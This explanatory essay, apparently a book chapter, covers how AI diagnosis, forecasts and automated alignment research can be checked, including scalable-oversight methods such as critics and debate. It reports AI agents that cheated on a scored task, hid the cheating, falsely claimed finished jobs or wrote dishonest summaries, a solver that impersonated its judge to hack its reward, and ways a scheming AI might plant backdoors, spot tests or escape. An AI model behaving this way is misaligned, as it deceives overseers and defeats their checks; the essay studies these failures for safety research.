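Doctors also make judgments that only later events confirm. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The panel questions a simulated patient, proposes and debates diagnoses, and weighs what each test might reveal against its price. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced the results, and *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives them in more detail.

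| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% with textbooks and web searches, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

A few dozen cases would be enough to detect gaps this large, so luck is less of a concern than the choice of comparison group. Hospitals normally give very hard cases to specialists or teams of doctors, but the study compared MAI-DxO only with generalists. Access to reference materials also made a big difference. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an earlier announcement, reported an accuracy more than four times the physicians', but in the new study the ratio was about 2.3 when physicians could look things up. A Chinese report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), says that much of the improvement came from better underlying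 models and that Microsoft's panel added to it.

Simulated cases are easy to score because somebody already knows the diagnosis. Researchers don't have to wait to find out what was wrong with the patient, so they can mark an answer in seconds. They can also give the same case to a hundred systems and change one detail to see what happens.

Doctors may never learn whether they diagnosed a living patient correctly. Suppose a doctor decides that a woman's chest pain is indigestion and sends her home. If she doesn't come back, she may have recovered, or she may have gone to another hospital with a heart attack. Doctors also investigate further mainly when they suspect something serious, so they tend to confirm the diagnoses they already believed and miss the ones they dismissed. Published cases leave out most of this uncertainty because journals prefer cases with a clear answer.

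Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than confusing two harmless rashes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would have been better off. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, to study real patients, which should provide better evidence on this.

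### Where waiting doesn't help

The answer to a question about 2050 will arrive long after people have stopped using the model that made the forecast. ForecastBench's longest questions look only a year ahead, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian article written by an AI agent. Asking many long-range questions at once is of limited help, because a single war or depression could affect most of the answers. If the differences in score on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05, 400 questions provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

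People who rely on long-range forecasts therefore have to assume that skill carries over from short questions to long ones, and from familiar subjects to new ones. Forecasts of AI progress give them reason to be cautious. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

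A good overall record can hide failures of this kind. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and betting contracts. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the predictions were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Waiting doesn't help to check a forecast about a policy that nobody adopts. If a firm stays out of Brazil, for example, nobody can score a forecast of what its sales there would have been. Scoring only the cases where firms do enter would be misleading, because firms tend to enter when conditions already look good. High sales would partly reflect those conditions and not the decision to enter.

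Alexander makes the same point about elections. Voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is bad, and if it stays bad afterwards, a forecaster who predicted "if the opposition wins, the economy will be weak" will be right even if the opposition did no harm. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't do this with real history, but a model that predicts the game well may not predict real economies equally well. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones.

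Medical treatment has the same problem. Suppose an AI system predicts that 90% of patients who take a certain drug will recover within two weeks, and 90% do. Its Brier score is the best anyone could get without knowing which patients would recover. But if 90% of patients also recover without the drug, the drug is useless even though the prediction was accurate. Researchers can find this out only by using a comparison group, as in the trials of therapy chatbots, and doctors make many treatment choices that no trial has covered.

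### Checking forecasts for contradictions

One way to check a model's forecasts before the outcome is known is to ask it several related questions and look for answers that together break the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a series of such tests. In the examples below, *P* is "the bill passes by June" and *Q* is "the bill passes by December" unless the table gives another meaning.

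| Check | What must hold | A contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of *P* and not-*P* add up to 100% | 60% that the bill passes by June, 60% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 60% that the bill passes, 45% that lawmakers approve it |
| Consequence | If *P* implies *Q*, *P* can't be more likely than *Q* | 30% by June, 25% by December |
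| And/or | The chances of *P* and *Q* add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one | 50% for rain and 50% for wind, but 40% for both and 80% for at least one |

A contradiction proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and in some cases it also shows how to improve them. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, its two Brier scores (where lower is better) will add up to 0.52 whether or not the bill passes. If the model changed both answers to 50%, the scores would add up to 0.50. The researcher can be certain of this improvement without knowing anything about the bill.

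These checks work just as well on questions about 2050 or about policies that nobody will adopt, which can't be scored any other way. Doctors could use them too, for instance by listing the same symptoms in a different order and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

But a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Someone who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and a 95% chance of failing, passed the negation check. A model that answers 50% to every question passes all four checks in the table but is useless. Rewarding a model only for consistency during training could push it towards answers like these. Scoring it on questions that have already resolved would reveal the problem, but those scores can't show whether a model that predicts next month's petrol price well is also right about 2050.

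## Research on making AI safe

Some questions about powerful AI can't be safely settled by waiting to see what happens, the way a forecast of next year's economy usually can. The only conclusive test of whether a system would seize control given the chance is to give it the chance, and nobody may be able to undo a bad result. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. A leading plan is to have AI systems do much of this research.

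### Why it could be worth so much

The main argument for automating this work is that time may be short. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI may soon greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. If human researchers, who are slow and scarce, still had to do all the safety work, they would probably run out of time unless developers held back. Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers than to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the first could do much of the work needed to build the second.

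The value of this research is still only potential, and how large it is depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be without the research. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% rather than one in a million will think few things are worth more. For people who accept the danger, safety research fits the claim better than business advice or medical diagnosis does, because it is extremely valuable and the most important check is too dangerous to run.

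### Research that is unsafe to test

Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

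Research on AI capabilities gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. An idea for a new training method is hard to judge on paper, but a company can train a model with it and see whether benchmark scores rise. If they don't, the company has lost some money and computing time. Griffin claims only that these tests are safe, not that more capable AI is.

Researchers can't test an idea for aligning a superintelligence this way, because if the idea failed and the superintelligence caused a catastrophe, they could not try again. They could ask experts whether the idea looks good, but an AI trained on those opinions might learn to produce ideas that only look good. Griffin warns that if this difference in testing persists as AI takes over both kinds of research, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable.

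Researchers can safely test fixes on today's models. Anthropic, for example, could measure whether Claude flattered users less after new training. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably test such fixes only on models less capable than themselves, and the fixes may stop working on more capable ones.

### The overall safety assessment

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan might work:

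1. Developers confirm that a first AI agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. The agent and human researchers study a more capable successor.
3. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is scheming.
4. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which helps to assess the next agent.

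People do less of the research each time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, is roughly this kind of document. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and how well the model can keep secrets.

The plan would fail if an agent sabotaged the research or if nobody found a way to align the successor. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

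Researchers can't directly measure whether an agent would seize power, so they have to choose proxies. They can test whether it answers questions honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal activations, or test their methods on small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose a method finds the hidden goal in 95 of 100 such models. That result is exact, but someone still has to judge how often the method would find a goal that arose by accident in a far more capable model. Experts may disagree, and they may all be wrong.

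### Two tests that share an assumption

The assessment can also go wrong when every individual result is right. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. They run two tests, one of honesty and one that gives the agent a staged opportunity to steal a password. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a schemer passes each test 10% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, a schemer passes both 1% of the time. After two passes, the researchers calculate the chance of scheming as

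$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8} \approx 0.25\%$$

But both tests depend on the agent being unable to tell a test from real use. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a schemer can tell, and that it would then pass every test. Each test alone still misses 10% of schemers, so the researchers would see nothing wrong with either. But a schemer would pass both 5.3% of the time, and the chance that an agent that passes both is scheming would be 1.3%, about five times what the researchers calculated.

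| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming if the tests share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

Eight more tests make the researchers far more confident, although they have learned almost nothing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest an agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

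Alignment researchers have no superhuman, scheming AIs on which to try their tests, whereas a firm can try out its AI checker on a batch of payslips. Alignment results also rest on shared assumptions that can suddenly stop being true. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

Researchers could simplify the calculation by relying on a few key papers, but then they would have to trust whoever chose the papers, which might be an AI agent. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The map should help with assumptions people know they are making, such as the one about recognising tests, but it can't include assumptions nobody has noticed.

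### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers misjudge proxies and overlook shared assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why such errors may be harder to find in AI research:

1. Training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
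3. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human researchers differ more from one another.
4. Agents can produce so much research that an assessment may draw on far more studies than people could, with more hidden connections between them.
5. A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

The second problem seems the easiest to reduce, since reviewers can list each strange mistake once they have seen it. The third is harder because adding agents doesn't add independent opinions. A company could use models from several developers, but these may have been trained on much of the same text.

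In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do this kind of research well the first time, a much higher standard than scientists usually have to meet.

### Judging the work or the worker

People can have good reason to trust work they haven't checked. A patient who can't judge an operation, for example, can look up the surgeon's record. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a research paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. To evaluate the paper, a reviewer can read the argument and rerun the experiments, perhaps with help from AI. To evaluate the process, researchers can study how the AI behaves on tasks where they know the answer, or examine its internal workings,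 and then predict how it will behave where they can't check. Most real evaluations combine the two.

Each approach has limits. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance would let average online gig workers evaluate new work in string theory. Process evaluation works only if good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and a scheming AI could behave well only on the tasks people can check.

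Even if an agent isn't scheming, its good behaviour on one task may not carry over to another. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still design tests with the same gaps.

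Carlsmith is more hopeful overall because some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. Some of it aims to improve a metric, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people can settle disagreements with experiments or proofs. The hardest part to evaluate is conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a superintelligence is safe. In that research, people can do little except think about the arguments. Carlsmith proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

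Carlsmith's plan depends on whether people can separate routine experiments from work that requires judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments contain many judgment calls. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. The plan could work well if most of these decisions matter little, but if a few of them determine the conclusion, a large body of automated experiments could mislead the people who rely on it.

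### AI work that looks better than it is

In an April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI agents that produced misleading work without seeming to scheme. He had several agents try different ways to improve a score, then asked another to merge their work. One approach had done well by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't flag this, but admitted it immediately when Greenblatt asked. Another agent ran a script to set up some computers and got error messages, but reported that the job was done.

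A second AI that reviewed the work often caught such problems, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it that there were none. Agents that cheated accomplished less but looked more successful, so reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt's instructions and checks for specific faults fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded AIs for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade.

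The account rests mainly on Greenblatt's personal use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard jobs that agents did without supervision. Greenblatt expected these faults to be much rarer in ordinary programming. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that they would shrink greatly within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts were for jobs about as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus. Greenblatt thought similar faults would very likely persist in work where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing.

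Some later evidence supports the more hopeful forecasts. Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished a task.

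In the coding test, though, the examiners already knew what had gone wrong, so a developer can easily measure this kind of dishonesty and train against it. Models' honesty about research results has improved less clearly. When Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique, both made their results look better than they were. Greenblatt's prediction about the hardest work is still largely untested, because testing it requires someone who can tell whether that work is good.

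### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, has long argued that people can automate this research because evaluating it is easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he points out that customers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and that companies assess employees in far less time than they spend working.

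His evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. A paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews might take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees reached the same decision about whether to accept a paper in 77% of cases.

If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The committees' actual agreement was only about two fifths of the way from that level to perfect, so the reviews contained real information but were far from consistent. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. In Si and colleagues' study of AI research ideas, reviewers rated the AI's proposals much lower once someone had carried them out.

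Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, this would also hold back human research, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good reply to people who think nobody can judge any of this research. It is weaker against Bowkis and colleagues, who accept that people can judge much of it but expect AI to make the remaining errors harder to find.

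Leike recognises the problem himself. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that AI would have an incentive to propose ideas that look good to people but have hidden flaws. His 2022 essay describes a malicious AI that plants a weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. Leike adds that if running the code is too dangerous, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

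### Agents that improved alignment scores

Two experiments in 2026 showed that AI agents can do alignment research well when a program can score the result. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI that knows more than they do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

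$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 70% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Results on new problems are more informative, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and found ways to raise their scores that defeated the purpose of the test. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They also adapted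 another successful method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because they had not adapted it well.

People could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took Wen and colleagues far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's argument as it applies to current AI. But Wen and colleagues expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results.

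*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports the second experiment. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and following harmful requests. The experiment used public benchmarks to score the results. For each fault, the best method also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

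Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the people couldn't revise their ideas. But it shows that agents can search through many possible fixes cheaply, at about $4 an hour.

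The agents also worked on a model slightly more capable than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Even with good benchmarks, some effects were easy to miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. The winning methods all passed this check, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The tests were too small to confirm a drop of that size in any one model. Claude models also did the research, checked the code for cheating, and conducted and judged the main audits, so they may have missed the same problems at each stage. Some of the benchmarks used fixed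 rules instead.

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### How much of the field can have a score

Leike is optimistic that much of alignment research can be measured. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists several areas that already have scores. Training strong models with weak teachers is scored by the performance gap recovered (PGR). To score the behaviour of current models, one AI can put another in difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges how the second responds. Leike says decisions requiring research taste, such as which question to pursue, take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time.

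That small fraction still limits how much automation can speed up research. If AI does a share *f* of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating 95% of the work makes research at most 20 times as fast, while automating 99% makes it up to 100 times as fast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that getting a lot of work out of an automated research system would require automating 99% or 99.9% of tasks. Even if judgment takes only 5% of researchers' time now, they would have to spend all their time on it to keep up with research that moved 20 times as fast.

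The time a task takes is also a poor measure of its importance. A researcher may spend a month running an experiment and an afternoon deciding what it implies about a future model, but the safety assessment depends on that decision. Leike (2026) himself wrote in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He and his colleagues had chosen the weak-teacher problem partly because progress on it might help people supervise this less measurable work. But in January he reported that a major effort in 2025 had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers.

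Researchers may not have a way to score some faults in time. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has a benchmark for a fault that first appears in a new, more capable model. Other faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days. One machine can test 48 fixes a day if each attempt takes 30 minutes, but only about ten a month if each takes three days.

Researchers could at least measure how well agents make some of the necessary judgments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects whose results are known but came out after the agents' training data ended. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. This would show how many planted errors reviewers catch, although agents' accidental errors may be different.

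## Methods for checking work that people cannot judge directly

Without proof checkers, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be nearly useless, because nobody could read it. The difficulty of checking work therefore depends partly on the tools people have. If researchers can build similar tools for safety research or professional reports, such work may not stay hard to check.

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a crude version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, letting people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they worked on difficult tasks. The participants did much better with the assistant than they or it did alone.

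### Whether checking is easier than doing

Scalable oversight depends on work being easier to check than to do, at least when the checker has help. Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that checking is usually easier, and Leike agrees. For example, people who couldn't build a chair can decide whether to buy one after sitting in it for a minute.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. He says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. A desk and chair that feel fine in the shop may hold the neck at an awkward angle, and hours later the buyer has a sore neck without knowing why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects AI's alignment research to have hidden flaws too, because the people who order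 it won't know what to look for.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too hard. Someone who can't spot a bad chair, for example, would probably have even more trouble building a good one. Wentworth's argument also doesn't require most things to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on a powerful system having a property they can't check, being able to check everything else hardly helps.

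Wentworth also gives a mathematical counterexample, in which a task is trivial to do but impossible to check in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The usual reply is that a client doesn't have to accept every program. If a worker delivers one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the client can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high would need precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller one instead.

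This works if the worker is honest and an easily checked version exists. A dishonest worker might hide a flaw in a program that looks fine. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, points out that an attacker needs only one security hole, while a reviewer must rule out all of them. Defenders of Christiano's view reply that a hole is easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it, so a second AI could do the searching. But if the second AI finds nothing, the client still doesn't know that the code is safe. A clean result is more reassuring if the AI usually finds the holes that exist, and researchers can measure how often it does by planting some.

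### Splitting a task into parts

People who can't judge a long piece of work may be able to judge small pieces of it. In task splitting, an AI breaks a large question into smaller ones, and keeps splitting them until each is small enough for a person to answer. The answers are then combined, level by level, into a verdict on the whole. For the Brazil memo, the AI might split the question of whether the firm would make money into questions about demand, tariffs and rivals. It might then split the question about demand into how many households could afford the product and how many already own something similar.

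The main drawback is the time this takes. If people split a question into ten, then split each part into ten twice more, they have 1,000 small questions to answer. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours. AI could answer most of them, but then people would again be relying on answers they hadn't checked.

Some of the small questions may also be as hard as the original. The Brazil question will always include whether Brazilians will like the product, however finely someone splits it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each small question correctly, whereas in alignment research experts will disagree about some of them. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

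The answers can also be right individually and mislead when people combine them, as with safety tests that share an assumption.

### AI critics

People can have an AI critic look for errors in a piece of work instead of examining every part themselves. The critic receives the task and a proposed answer, and returns a verdict with reasons. A person or a weaker model then judges whether the answer is right.

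*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers that the proposer defended without a critic. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

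Critics raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where they helped, they did so mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

A critic seems to have helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, treating the objection as an opinion to weigh. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they can't rule out that more capable models simply benefit more. But a company could test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

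Running a critic takes few resources, since a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing. Critics sometimes invent problems, and the time people spend on these false alarms may be a greater burden than running the critic.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue opposite sides, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Each model can therefore earn reward by exposing the other's mistakes.

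A debate can reduce a complicated question to a simple one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

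In theory, the saving is enormous. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the disputed work as a calculation made of *s* simple steps, each of which turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts them all or names one step that is wrong. The judge then needs to read at most

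$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute, then three more for its two inputs and its claimed result. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the one who is right can always find the faulty step. Real debaters may not be able to. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has already appeared in experiments without anyone trying to produce it.

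### Arguments too long to refute

Prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation* introduces, changes who has to find the mistake:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, in the same way, until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

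The estimator doesn't have to find a flaw. If the prover has hidden a mistake where neither debater can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to the smaller claims, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can then win on average with roughly as much computation as the prover uses.

Some true arguments lose under this method. If an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, its conclusion is about 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. When nobody can tell 99.9% from 99%, an honest prover can't defend the argument. The method therefore works only if the prover can find a version of its argument that doesn't depend on such small differences. Long chains of plausible steps are common in strategy and in research on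 future AI, so this requirement could exclude some of the most useful work.

The method has a mathematical proof, but the proof's first version had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants said which statement they believed before and after reading one debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

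Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. A 600-word debate takes only about three minutes to read. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and more than two in five people were still wrong after the debate.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments of a debate in a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier, because in groups of similar AI judges, a minority that started out right gave in more often than a minority that started out wrong. In groups of different models, a minority that started out wrong gave in more often.

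Weaker AI models gained less from debate than people did. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debate.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can stop a model from exploiting its judge's mistakes during training. They trained a Gemini model, the solver, on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised each solution and received the remaining share as its reward. If six of the eight votes favoured the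 solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it used some kind of impersonation in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
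|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The lack of a later decline matters more than the two extra points, because developers can stop training when accuracy starts to fall only if they have an answer key to measure it, as they do with mathematics problems.

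Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic wrote so much that the judge nearly always sided with it, right or wrong. The limit also makes the critic less useful, since a short critique may be too brief to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, critics made up quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made training more reliable in that case, although extra rounds had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training.

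Debate training also takes longer, and it may work less well outside mathematics because false objections can be harder to expose than they are in a calculation. For example, a false objection to a business plan may sound as reasonable as a true one.

### When the AI outgrows its overseer

Oversight that works when a system is slightly more capable than its overseer might fail when the gap is larger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games in which one AI tries to catch or resist another. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

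$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues estimated how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, which they took from a website where people vote on the better of two models' answers. An overseer whose game rating equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of success, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. The researchers then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general ability is rated 400 points above the overseer's.

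| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random in Debate would succeed 50% of the time, so its large lead over the other games overstates how much better it is. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly became more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced a working flaw.

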